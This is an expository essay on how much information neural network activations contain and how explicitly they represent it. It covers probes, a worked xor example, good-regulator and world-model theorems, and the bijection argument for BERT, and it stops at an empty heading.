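# Information-Theoretic Sufficiency and Explicit Representation in Neural Networks

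## What is the difference between containing information and representing it?

A neural network takes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, and computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way to an output. Researchers study activations to find out what information a network holds about the world, such as the part of speech of a word or the object in a picture. The activations may contain enough information for someone with unlimited computing power to recover such a fact, but in a form that neither the network's later stages nor an outside investigator can use without a lot of further work.

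Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures how much information something contains, but not how that information is represented. People who say that a network "represents" something usually mean more than that it contains the information. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrated the difference with a photograph of a lion, shown as a picture and as a hex dump, which is the file's raw bytes written out as characters. The hex dump contains as much information as the picture, but only the picture would help a person facing the lion.

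### Information, and why computing never adds any

Write X for the input and Z for the activations at some chosen point in the network. After training, the weights stay put, so Z = f(X) for a fixed function f, and the same input always produces the same activations. Write T for the fact of interest. T varies from input to input, so one can treat it as a random variable and ask how uncertain it is. The standard measure is entropy:

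H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

This is the average uncertainty about T in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has 0. The conditional entropy H(T | Z) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who has seen Z. Subtracting one from the other gives the mutual information:

I(T; Z) = H(T) − H(T | Z)

Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing Z removes from the uncertainty about T. Its definition assumes an observer who knows the full joint distribution of T and Z and can evaluate any function of Z, however much computation that takes. No network layer or researcher fits this description.

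The data-processing inequality covers what happens when information passes through a computation. If T bears on Z only by way of X, then

I(T; Z) ≤ I(T; X)

so no amount of processing adds information about T. Each layer of an ordinary feedforward network is a function of the layer before it, and the information about T can therefore only stay level or fall from layer to layer.

When it stays level all the way from the input, Z is sufficient for T:

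I(T; Z) = I(T; X)

A network's activations Z are sufficient for a target T if someone who has seen Z would not change their odds on T after also seeing the input X. By Blackwell's theorem, they can then make decisions that depend on T as well from Z as from X. A network that copies its input meets this standard for every T. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields use the word "representation", describes the usual remedy, the information bottleneck principle. It holds that the best activations for a task are both sufficient and minimal, meaning that they keep nothing irrelevant to the task. Minimality rules out copying but does not constrain the format. For example, if a network encrypts an answer with many possible values using one fixed key and discards the rest of the input, the ciphertext is sufficient and minimal because it matches the answer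 one to one, but nobody without the key could use it.

### Probes

Nobody can compute I(T; Z) directly for a large network, because nobody has the true distribution. Researchers train a probe instead, a separate model that predicts T from Z while the network itself stays untouched. The probe that Alain and Bengio used is linear:

q(t | z) = softmax(Wz + b)

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and turns the sums into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights W and biases b to minimise cross-entropy, the average negative log probability, in bits, that the probe assigns to the correct answer. The set of functions a probe may use is called its probe family. Linear probes are one such family, and networks with one hidden layer are another.

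Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, spelled out how a probe's score relates to the information. If H_q(T | Z) is the probe's cross-entropy, then

I(T; Z) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | Z)

and the shortfall equals the average divergence between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. A good score therefore puts a floor under the information in the activations. A bad score puts no ceiling on it, since the fault may lie with the probe.

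Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes throughout ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict the object in the picture. The probe on the input was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first of the sixteen blocks and 31% after the last, and it rarely rose from one block to the next. By the data-processing inequality, the last block cannot have held more information about the object than the raw pixels did, so the error fell because the information was in a format that was easier for a linear probe to read.

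That reading is complicated by the fact that Alain and Bengio pooled each channel of a layer into a single number to keep the probes small, so the probe at the input received three numbers and the probe at the end received 2,048. This difference must account for some of the fall in error, but the error still dropped from 77% to 51% across the six consecutive blocks that all have 1,024 channels. Pooling also discards information about position, and the inequality is guaranteed to hold only for whole layers, not for their pooled summaries. The safest description is that a probe that pools and then takes weighted sums could extract much more information from the late layers than from the early ones, although the early layers contained at least as much.

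### One bit in two formats

A toy case shows the same thing with nothing left to estimate. Let T and K be two independent fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and let a network have just two activations:

Z = (T xor K, K)

where xor gives 1 if its two arguments differ and 0 if they match. Cryptographers will recognise a one-time pad one bit long, with the key lying next to the ciphertext. There are four equally likely cases.

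| T | K | First activation (T xor K) | Second activation (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, T is 0 when the two activations agree and 1 when they differ, so the pair determines T. Therefore H(T | Z) = 0, and I(T; Z) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is the full entropy of T.

Taken alone, the first activation is 0 in the top row, where T is 0, and in the bottom row, where T is 1. It is 1 in the two middle rows, where T also takes each value once. Either value leaves T equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the activation carries 0 bits about T. The second activation is K, which is independent of T by construction, so it also carries 0 bits. An investigator who examined this network one neuron at a time would find no information about T.

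A linear reader that sees both activations, a and k, still can't get T right in every row. It computes a score s = b + w₁a + w₂k and guesses T = 1 whenever s is above zero. The scores are b and b + w₁ + w₂ in the two rows where T is 0, and b + w₁ and b + w₂ in the two rows where T is 1. Both pairs have the same average, whatever the weights. To get every row right, the reader would need the first pair to be at or below zero and the second pair above it, but then the second pair would have a higher average. The reader can get three of the four rows right by guessing 1 whenever a + k exceeds ½, which is wrong only in the second row of the table.

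A logistic probe does worse than that. It converts the same score s into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that T is 1. Its loss in bits is g(s) in a row where T is 0 and g(−s) in a row where T is 1, where g(s) = log₂(1 + e^s). Because g is convex, the average of g over two scores is at least g of their average. If m is the average score that both pairs share, the average loss is at least g(m) on the T = 0 rows and at least g(−m) on the T = 1 rows. The average of those two bounds is at least g(0), which is exactly 1 bit. Setting all the weights to zero gives a loss of 1 bit, so this is the minimum, and the lower bound on the information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

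So the best threshold is right 75% of the time, while the best logistic probe ignores its input and gives even odds. These results are compatible because cross-entropy penalises misplaced confidence. Compared with giving even odds, any other logistic probe here adds more loss on the row it gets wrong than it removes on the other three. A probe's results therefore depend on how it is trained and scored, as well as on its family.

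A slightly richer family can compute T. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute max(0, a + k) − 2·max(0, a + k − 1), which equals T in all four rows.

Now add a third activation:

Z′ = (T xor K, K, T)

The mutual information with T is still 1 bit, which is all the information T contains. The information about everything else is also unchanged, because Z and Z′ can each be computed from the other. But a linear reader can now get every row right by putting all its weight on the third activation, and the logistic probe's gain approaches the full bit as that weight grows. Any reversible change to the activations leaves mutual information the same, so we can't use a measure of the total information about T to distinguish a format that makes T easy to read from one that doesn't.

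Physiologists encounter this distinction in biological neurons. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* treats the mutual information between a neuron's response and an object's identity as an upper bound. It separately measures how well a linear decoder can tell the objects apart, because neurons that carry similar amounts of information can differ in how separable they make the objects.

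### Four claims that share a verb

Someone who writes that a network represents T may mean that T is recoverable from the activations in principle, that T is easy to read from them, that the network computed T, or that the network uses T. No two of these claims are equivalent, since small changes to the toy network can make one true and the other false.

Whether T is recoverable from a representation depends on the mutual information between them, and T is recoverable from both Z and Z′. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) calls this "encoding" and requires only that the mutual information exceed some threshold. Sufficiency is a stronger condition, which requires the representation to keep all the information the input contains about T.

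In the same work, decodability depends on the representation, the family of readouts and the tolerance for error. With linear readouts and no errors allowed, Z′ is decodable but Z is not. One of the work's examples of information without decodability uses the square of a number M, from which no linear readout can tell M from −M. No nonlinear readout can either, because squaring removes the sign, so the example mixes lost information with an awkward format. In the xor case no information is lost, and only the format makes decoding difficult.

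The activations alone do not reveal whether the network computed T, because that depends on the input. If the input was T and K as two separate bits, the third slot of Z′ holds a copy of T, but if the input was the scrambled pair (T xor K, K), the network had to compute T. The activations are identical in both cases, so a probe would score the same. A jump in readability does not prove learning, either. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random, untrained weights cut a linear probe's error from 8% to 2%.

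Whether a network uses a variable depends on what its later layers do with it. If the toy network's output is simply K, the third slot still holds T intact, but the output would be the same without it. According to *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, a system does not use a variable if setting it by hand to one value and then to another leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged. This test is easy to misapply. If the later layers output T but compute it from the first two slots, with the two hidden units described above, and ignore the third, a linear probe still finds T in the third slot, but overwriting that slot changes nothing. An investigator could easily conclude that the network does not use T, even though its entire output is T.

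Information that experimenters can decode from the brain may go unused by the brain itself. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes a scanning experiment in which people judged the category of shapes. Experimenters could decode the category from both early visual cortex and a later region, the lateral occipital complex. Decoding from the later region worked only when the person answered correctly, while decoding from early visual cortex showed no such difference. This suggests that behaviour drew only on the later region, though a correlation with correct answers is weaker evidence than an intervention would be.

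Authors use "represent" for different claims on this list, often without saying which. *Readout Representation* (2025) defines representation by readout, so a feature represents a signal exactly when a stated readout method recovers that signal from it, whatever caused the feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) uses "represented" for everything decodable and asks for separate evidence that later computation uses it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) counts a state as a representation only if its content affects how the system operates on it, and notes that high mutual information does not entail that any such state exists.

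Baker and colleagues sort the usages into three levels (information, usable information and used information) but don't favor one, arguing that different research projects need different ones. That seems right, although information alone has a limitation, which they illustrate with prism glasses that swap left and right. A person wearing them will reach for things on the wrong side, even though the statistical dependence between the scene and the brain's response is as strong as before. On a purely informational account, nothing has been misrepresented, so anyone who wants to say that a network got something wrong internally will need one of the stronger notions.

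### Explicit to which reader?

From here on, "explicit representation" means information in a form that a simple, specified kind of reader can use directly. Philosophers debated what "explicit" means long before researchers probed language models. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) attributes to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn the classical view that a system represents a content explicitly if it contains a distinct physical unit that encodes that content, like a word on a page. On this view, the third slot of Z′ would count as an explicit representation.

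In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh shifted the question from what information is present to what a reader must do to get it. He held that ordinary intuitions about explicitness are confused and even inconsistent, and proposed a criterion of constant-time processing. Roughly, information is explicit if the system can retrieve it in a number of steps that does not grow with the size of the structure that holds it. Kirsh later treated explicitness as a matter of degree, so that the more computation a creature must do to extract information, the less explicit that information is for it. For example, the numeral 5 and the phrase "the fifth root of 3125" refer to the same number, but the phrase is less explicit, though the difference nearly disappears for someone who has memorised the powers of five. Andy Clark drew on Kirsh's work in *The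 Presence of a Symbol* (1992) to argue that one cannot separate a code from the processes that operate on it. Steiner disagrees and defends an answer closer to the classical one.

Neuroscientists settled on a more practical definition. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, define an explicit representation as one whose format lets biological neurons decode the content in a single step. In practice this means a linear readout, because a single neuron could plausibly compute a weighted sum of its inputs. In vision, the standard example, signals leaving the retina contain all the information about objects that the visual system will get, but no weighted sum of them will pick out a face. *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells* describes the later stages of vision as gradually untangling these signals until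 object identity is linearly readable in the inferior temporal cortex. Much of the work on language models has adopted the same convention.

The linear convention and the classical view classify some cases differently. If T and K are stored as the pair (T + K, T − K), a linear reader can recover T as half the sum of the two numbers, so T is explicit by the linear convention but not by the classical view, because no single unit stands for it. The linear convention and Kirsh's account also give different results for the xor network. Comparing two bits takes one short step for almost any machine, so T is close to explicit in Z by Kirsh's standard, but it is not explicit at all by the linear standard. If recovering T required xoring a thousand bits, a machine working through them in order would need a thousand times the work, and T would not be explicit by either standard.

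Kirsh's account makes explicitness relative to a creature's resources: what it has memorised, what it can do in parallel, and what counts as a step. The linear convention looks more objective because it specifies the reader in advance, but it does not settle which activations the reader may use, how many examples it may be trained on, or how much error is tolerable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which covers the idea that networks store concepts as directions in activation space, makes the related point about earlier probing work that decodability is a matter of degree, because the same information may take very different amounts of data or decoder complexity to extract.

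A linear reader may also not resemble the real one. Baker and colleagues note that it may be too weak, since single neurons can do nonlinear things, and also too strong, since real neurons connect to few others and cannot take a weighted sum over a whole region. For artificial networks, the first concern matters more. The next operation in a network is often a weighted sum, which supports using a linear reader, but a block with a hidden layer can compute an xor in one pass.

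Ritchie and colleagues make the opposite objection, that linear classifiers will exploit any difference between conditions, including differences that the brain does not use. They cite a study in which a classifier identified visual motion with 86% accuracy from primary visual cortex but only 65% from V5/MT+, the region that specialises in motion. Part of this problem comes from brain scanners, which average over many neurons, whereas researchers can record every activation of an artificial network exactly. But a linear probe can still exploit differences that the artificial network does not use, which is why researchers compare a probe's score with its score on control tasks, where the labels are random.

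Baker and colleagues also raise a possibility that fits neither standard well. Every sighted person's brain contains a complicated decoder that extracts objects from that person's own retinal signals. One could therefore say that a retina represents objects only for its owner, just as an encrypted file represents its contents only to those who hold the key. A network's later layers are trained together with its earlier ones, so they may well have learned a similar decoder. If so, a format that no linear probe can decode could still be convenient for the network itself.

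## Does optimal behaviour require an internal model of the world?

Since 1970, several authors have tried to prove the common assumption that an agent that does well at a hard task has an internal model of its world. A strong enough theorem would let researchers infer what a network represents from its performance alone. The existing theorems establish less than the papers' titles suggest. Some show which situations an agent must tell apart, and others show what an observer could infer from its behaviour, but none determines the format in which the agent stores information. An older result about the value of information explains why.

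### What a signal is worth

In papers of 1951 and 1953, to which *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) traces the idea, the statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of information is better than another for every decision-maker, whatever they want. Let T be the fact of interest and Z a signal about it, such as a test result or a network's activations, with probabilities p(z | t). A decision problem adds a prior p(t), a set of actions and a utility u(t, a). Someone who sees Z chooses a policy π(a | z), and the most they can expect to get is

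V(Z) = max over π of Σ p(t) p(z | t) π(a | z) u(t, a)

with the sum running over every fact, signal and action.

Blackwell's theorem compares Z with another signal, W. V(Z) is at least as high as V(W) in every decision problem exactly when someone could produce W by adding noise to Z. In symbols, there must be fixed probabilities γ(w | z), the same whatever T is, such that

p(w | t) = Σ γ(w | z) p(z | t)

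with the sum running over z. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, a lecture on the subject, treats each signal as a matrix of probabilities and the added noise, or garbling, as a random transformation of it. Take a medical test that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the patient is ill. Flipping one result in eight at random turns it into a test that is right 80% of the time, so the 90% test is at least as good for every doctor, whatever their priorities.

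If adding noise to Z produces W, someone who has Z can add that noise and then follow any policy designed for W. To prove the converse, suppose that adding noise cannot turn Z into W. The tables p(w | t) that one can produce from Z form a closed convex set, and W's own table lies outside it, so a plane separates the two. The coefficients of that plane, adjusted for the prior, define a utility function under which W does better than Z.

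The condition is much stricter than requiring more bits. Knowing a playing card's suit gives 2 bits of information and knowing whether it is a court card gives only 0.78, but a gambler betting on court cards would find the second more useful.

Now recode the signal. Let Z′ = g(Z), where g is invertible. Any policy π for Z has a counterpart for Z′,

π′(a | z′) = π(a | g⁻¹(z′))

which takes the same actions in the same circumstances, so V(Z′) is at least V(Z). The same argument with g and its inverse swapped shows that V(Z) is at least V(Z′). The two are therefore equal in every decision problem. The two versions of the xor network, only one of which a linear reader could decode, are worth exactly the same to any decision-maker. An unaltered copy of the input is the case where g changes nothing, and no signal that a network computes from its input can be worth more than that copy.

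All this depends on taking the maximum over policies π, including those that first break a cipher, without counting the computation required. It also assumes that the decision-maker uses information well. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* studies distortions of Bayesian beliefs that don't depend on the signal, and finds that Bayes' law is the only rule in that class under which more information never hurts and always helps with some decision. A network that decodes its signals badly may well do worse with a more informative one. If decoding is perfect and its computation is ignored, every invertible format allows equally good decisions, so a theorem that starts from optimal decisions alone cannot single out one format.

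### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that successful behaviour requires a model is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). In their setup, a system's state S varies at random and a regulator produces a response R. State and response together determine an outcome, and a regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the system's state, R = h(S). They concluded that successful regulation requires making a model, and that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

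To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator's responses sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another, and that these outcomes have overall probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the regulator favours the more common outcome slightly more, so that the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy falls from 0.97 bits to 0.88, so the original regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator may still alternate between responses that lead to the same outcome, but this has no benefit, and the simplest optimal regulator uses only one of them.

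This proves that the simplest optimal regulator is deterministic, but not that it contains a model. The regulator in the proof sees S directly, and h can be any function. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, noted that a regulator that just passes S along would count as a model of S, and wrote that the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" in mathematics. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that h could be constant. For example, if locking a door keeps it shut in any weather, a regulator that always locks it is optimal and counts as a model of the weather under this definition.

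Low entropy is also an odd measure of success. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a regulator that could try to clear rubbish from a city's streets, with mixed results, but does nothing because streets that are always full of rubbish are more predictable. Conant and Ashby were open about their choice of measure. They also acknowledged that some regulators do just as well without being models, but set these aside as unnecessarily complex.

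### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth began with a regulator that receives data X, which bear on S but may not determine it, and chooses a response to maximise expected utility. For any x, the best response depends only on the posterior P(S | x), the probabilities of the system's states given the data. If two inputs give the same posterior, the same response is optimal for both. So the simplest optimal regulator acts as if it computed the posterior and chose its response from that alone. But a regulator that maps X directly to the response, without representing the posterior internally, could behave identically.

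To make the regulator store information internally, Wentworth split the data into two rounds. The regulator first sees X and writes a memory, M(X), then loses access to X. New data, Y, then arrive and determine which game the regulator is playing, meaning how its response and the system's state combine to produce an outcome. The regulator must choose its response using only M(X) and Y. Similarly, a day nurse who did not see a patient overnight relies on the night nurse's note and whatever has come up since.

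Wentworth's result requires four conditions. The agent must decide optimally. The information must arrive in two rounds. The memory M must hold no more information than optimal play requires. Finally, the set of later games must be rich enough that whenever two inputs give different posteriors, at least one possible Y makes the best response different.

Suppose that x and x′ give the same posterior. They then pose the same problem in every later game, and the best strategy is the same for both. (Wentworth assumes that there is only one best strategy, to keep the proof short.) A memory that told them apart would hold something useless, so the smallest memory does not. Now suppose that x and x′ give different posteriors. In at least one later game the best responses differ. If M were the same for both, the agent would respond in the same way to both and get at least one of them wrong. Therefore

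M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(S | x) = P(S | x′)

This theorem is much better than the original. It concerns the agent's memory, which in a network would be a set of activations. It determines which inputs share a memory state but, as Wentworth says, not how those states encode the posterior.

That freedom can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. Suppose four equally likely inputs give S = 1 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. One agent stores these inputs, in order, as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another stores them as 3, 1, 4 and 2. Both memories are as small as possible and support perfect play. The best linear fit from the stored number to the probability explains 99% of the variance for the first agent and less than 1% for the second.

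The conclusion also depends on the agent having a reason to keep its memory small. Without one, it can set M = X and leave all the work until Y arrives, and a copy of the input is not a model. Only half of the conclusion then holds: inputs with different posteriors must get different memories. In the comments, Wentworth called the theorem a side project to the larger aim of finding out when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of its environment, and not only the environment's black-box behaviour.

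### Where the probabilities are

Wentworth's post concludes that M must store exactly the posterior. A commenter replied that this is only partly true. Quite different systems can require the same M, so nobody can recover the posterior from M alone. The agent as a whole must encode it, in M together with the policy that acts on M.

For example, let X have two equally likely values, x₁ and x₂, and let S be 0 or 1. In the later game, Y is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if S = 1. An optimal agent buys the ticket whenever the posterior probability that S = 1 is above the price.

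| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that S = 1, given x₁ | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Probability that S = 1, given x₂ | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Memory after x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| Memory after x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Agent buys with memory 0 | below 0.9 | below 0.7 |
| Agent buys with memory 1 | below 0.2 | below 0.4 |

The memory is the same single bit in both systems, and someone who recorded it over a million trials could not tell whether the agent had been built for A or for B. They could tell from the policy. At a price of 0.8, the agent with memory 0 buys in A and declines in B. At 0.3, the agent with memory 1 declines in A and buys in B. An investigator can find the posteriors by trying every price, because they are the thresholds at which the agent switches from buying to declining.

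If the price is always 0.5, even the policy does not reveal the posteriors, because both agents buy with memory 0 and decline with memory 1. This one game satisfies Wentworth's richness condition because the two posteriors call for different responses, so the theorem applies and M must separate x₁ from x₂. But neither agent contains the numbers 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 or 0.4. Forcing an agent to distinguish two posteriors therefore requires a much weaker condition than forcing it to encode their values.

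In a trained network, M would be activations, and the thresholds could be stored in the fixed weights of later layers. A linear probe fitted to predict the posterior from M would give 0.9 − 0.7M in system A and 0.7 − 0.3M in system B. Both fits are perfect, but their coefficients come from the labels the investigator supplied.

### Beliefs in the eye of the observer

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) aims for a theorem that covers every good regulator, including simple robots that seem to manage without a model. It treats the agent and its environment as two deterministic machines. The agent's state m determines its action. The environment responds by changing its state e and sending back a sensor reading, which changes the agent's state. An observer specifies the agent's goal by choosing a set of good pairs (m, e). The agent is a good regulator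 if there is a non-empty set K of good pairs that the two machines never leave once they are in it.

The observer can then attribute beliefs to the agent. When the agent is in state m, let

B(m) = the set of all e for which (m, e) is in K

and treat the agent as believing that the environment is in one of those states. These attributed beliefs have to change sensibly. If the agent acts and gets a sensor reading, every environment state compatible with its old belief, its action and the reading must belong to its new belief. Virgo and colleagues proved that this holds exactly when K is a set that the machines never leave. Successful regulation and consistent beliefs about how to stay within the goal are thus the same fact, written in two ways.

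Even a simple thermostat is enough. Suppose that the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 21 degrees and on at 19, and otherwise leaves it alone. K contains four pairs: on at 19, on at 20, off at 20 and off at 21. So B(on) is "19 or 20" and B(off) is "20 or 21". From "19 or 20" with the heater on, the room must go to 20 or 21. If the sensor reads 21, the thermostat switches to off, and 21 is in B(off). If it reads 20, the thermostat stays on, and 20 is in B(on). In the second case the reading gave the exact temperature, but the attributed belief went back to "19 or 20". Virgo and colleagues allow this as a form of forgetting.

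Virgo and colleagues also consider a doorstop as an extreme case. It has only one state and no dynamics, but it regulates the door, so the theorem covers it. Its "belief" is that the door is somewhere in K, which never changes. They call this model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose internal state changes with every clue and whose attributed beliefs would track real knowledge of the case.

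The model here lies in the interpreter. As Virgo and colleagues say, the observer decides where the agent ends, what its goal is and which K to use, and another observer could choose differently. The dynamics that permit an interpretation are real features of the agent and its surroundings, so the observer can't attribute just anything. But B(m) depends on K, a set of joint states of the agent and the environment, so someone who had only the agent's activations could not work out B(m). The theorem also holds for a doorstop, so it can't require any internal structure.

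### A model extracted from behaviour

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind make stronger assumptions about the agent and prove a stronger result. Their agent can pursue many different goals in an environment with finitely many states, all of which it can observe. They define a world model as an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. They show how to compute such an estimate using only the goals given to the agent and the actions it takes in response.

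The method uses either-or goals. The agent must take action a in state s, say, ten times. It succeeds if it first presses a left-hand button and then lands in s′ at most k times, or first presses a right-hand button and then lands in s′ more than k times. The first press is therefore a bet on how often the transition occurs. Suppose the true probability is 0.3. The chance of at most two landings in ten is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent therefore presses right for k = 0, 1 and 2, and left from k = 3 onwards. Because the switch comes at k = 3, the investigator estimates the probability as 3/10, or 0.3.

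Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for them. If the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, for goals made of up to n successive steps, then the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When the true transition probability is 0.3 and goals are 101 steps long, a perfect agent yields an estimate within 0.065 of the true value. An agent that succeeds half as often as a perfect one yields an estimate within 0.092. This accuracy comes mostly from the length of the goals. By contrast, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that cares only about the next state may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, even if it is optimal.

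In a test on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The average error in the extracted model was still low, and it shrank at about the predicted rate as goals got longer. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) treats uneven competence as normal and certifies the model one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on that transition.

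This establishes that the agent's behaviour contains a model of the world. Richens and colleagues extract the model from the agent's policy rather than its activations, and they do not claim that the agent uses it to plan. The policy covers the agent's response to every goal in every situation. On any one run, the agent faces one goal and produces one set of activations, and most of what the method recovers need not show up in them. In a fixed environment, the transition probabilities never vary, so their entropy is zero. Activations therefore can't carry any Shannon information about them, and if the network stores them anywhere, it does so in the weights.

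Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see everything. The result holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. With no time limit, an agent that wanders at random will eventually try action a in state s as often as the goal requires, without noticing. Its only real decision is which bet to take at the start, and Cifuentes remarks that all it needs to understand is the arithmetic. The probabilities have to be built into that choice, but the agent has no idea where it is. Cifuentes also notes that the theorem might fail if delay were penalised, and that an agent whose goals concern only what it can observe need not know the underlying world.

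Other work measures the information without giving a method for extracting it. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for one goal contains n log m bits about a world with n states and m actions. For an environment the size of the one that Richens and colleagues used, this is about 46 bits, while the transition table could have up to 1,900 independent entries. A policy for one goal therefore contains very little information about the world, which is why the extraction method needs so many goals. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) uses program length instead of probabilities. It treats the regulator and its world as coupled programs, and shows that pairs with little information in common become exponentially unlikely as a quantity called the complexity gap grows. Both results concern how much information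 the agent shares with its world, and the first paper explicitly makes no claim about the form of any model.

### What the theorems do force inside an agent

Theorems of this kind can constrain an agent's internals. The best of them show that certain distinctions must be present at a specific place in the agent, regardless of its architecture or who is observing it.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, does this for agents that are only good on average, that may act at random and that see only part of their world. The proof turns predictions into bets between two options. Suppose that the left-hand bet wins 75% of the time after one history, and the right-hand bet wins 75% of the time after another. If the agent's memory is the same after both histories, it must bet the same way after both. However it divides its bets, its success rate will average 50% across the two histories,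 when 75% was possible. An agent that loses less than a third of the achievable success on these bets must therefore have told the histories apart in memory. The proof does not depend on an interpreter or assume perfect play. It is limited to distinctions that affect the bets, and Nayebi notes that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that are never tested by its goals.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka et al., 2026) gives a similar result for agents that must work out which environment they are in. Suppose a robot reaches identical junctions in two buildings, where the exit is to the left in one and to the right in the other. Because the junctions look the same, the robot must use its memory to choose correctly. The paper quantifies how much that memory must differ between the buildings. If the robot falls short of optimal performance by a tenth of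 what it would lose by always choosing wrongly at the junction, the distributions of its memory in the two buildings must differ by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best possible decoder could then identify the building from the robot's memory at least 90% of the time.

This is a strong claim about activations, but it places no restriction on the decoder, and Yamin and colleagues stress that separating the buildings does not make their transition probabilities decodable. To decode those, they also assume that the memory is good enough to predict the value of a further set of goals, each of which tests what happens one step ahead. Most of the model comes from this assumption, which places no limit on how complicated the predictor may be. Nayebi's strongest result on shared structure has the same limitation. Under assumptions of minimality, two agents that approach perfect play must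 end up drawing the same distinctions, up to an invertible recoding, which is also the only difference between the readable and unreadable versions of the xor network.

How far these results apply to a network depends on whether its memory is limited. A recurrent network fits the two-round set-up well because it carries a fixed number of activations from one step to the next. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, keeps activations for every earlier token in its context and can use them when the question arrives. Little therefore forces it to summarise X beforehand, and a near-copy of the input could satisfy every theorem described here.

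The best argument for expecting a usable format relies on limits on computation, which none of these proofs includes. After a network forms a memory, it has only so many layers left to play whatever game comes next. In the example with four inputs, those layers can easily undo scrambled labels with a four-entry table. But thirty independent yes-or-no facts can combine in about a billion ways, too many for a network to store a separate entry for each. If it has to answer questions about any of those facts, its code must have some regularity that the later layers can use. This is a good reason to expect some structure in a capable network's activations, but the structure only has to suit those layers and may not suit a linear probe.

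## How much information about its input does a network keep?

A network that copied its input would be sufficient for every fact about that input, and transformer language models come close to this. Almost all of them produce different activations for different texts, so someone with unlimited computing power could work out the whole text from the activations. The activations are therefore sufficient for everything the text reveals, including things the model never learned anything about.

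### The bijection argument

Pimentel and colleagues made this argument in 2020 about BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT turns each word of a sentence into a vector, called an embedding, that also depends on the words around it. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two embeddings are identical, whether they come from different sentences or from different positions in one sentence, and considered this a mild assumption. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so embeddings drawn at random from a continuous space would have zero chance of coinciding.

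On this assumption, every sentence S has its own sequence of embeddings, BERT(S), and an inverse function, BERT⁻¹, leads back from the embeddings to the sentence. Let T be any property of the sentence, such as which words are verbs. The data-processing inequality applies both to computing the embeddings from the sentence and to computing the sentence from the embeddings:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

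The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal, and the embeddings contain exactly as much information about T as the sentence does.

The proof holds for any property T, regardless of what BERT has learned. The embeddings are as sufficient for whether the sentence has a prime number of letters as they are for its grammar. A network with random weights would produce equally sufficient embeddings, provided it gave different inputs different embeddings. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that, if finding syntax means measuring mutual information, looking for it in embeddings is "nonsensical", because the answer is known before any experiment. Their advice to use the most accurate probe available rests on the same definition. They accepted that BERT might make syntax easier to extract, and urged researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously.

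The assumption needs more scrutiny than it received. A trained network is a fixed function, not a random draw, and several of its parts can give the same output for different inputs. ReLU, a common activation function, turns every negative number into 0. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and rescales the result, so it gives the same output for (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13). Counting sentences and vectors does not show that two different sentences never produce the same vector.

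### A proof for language models

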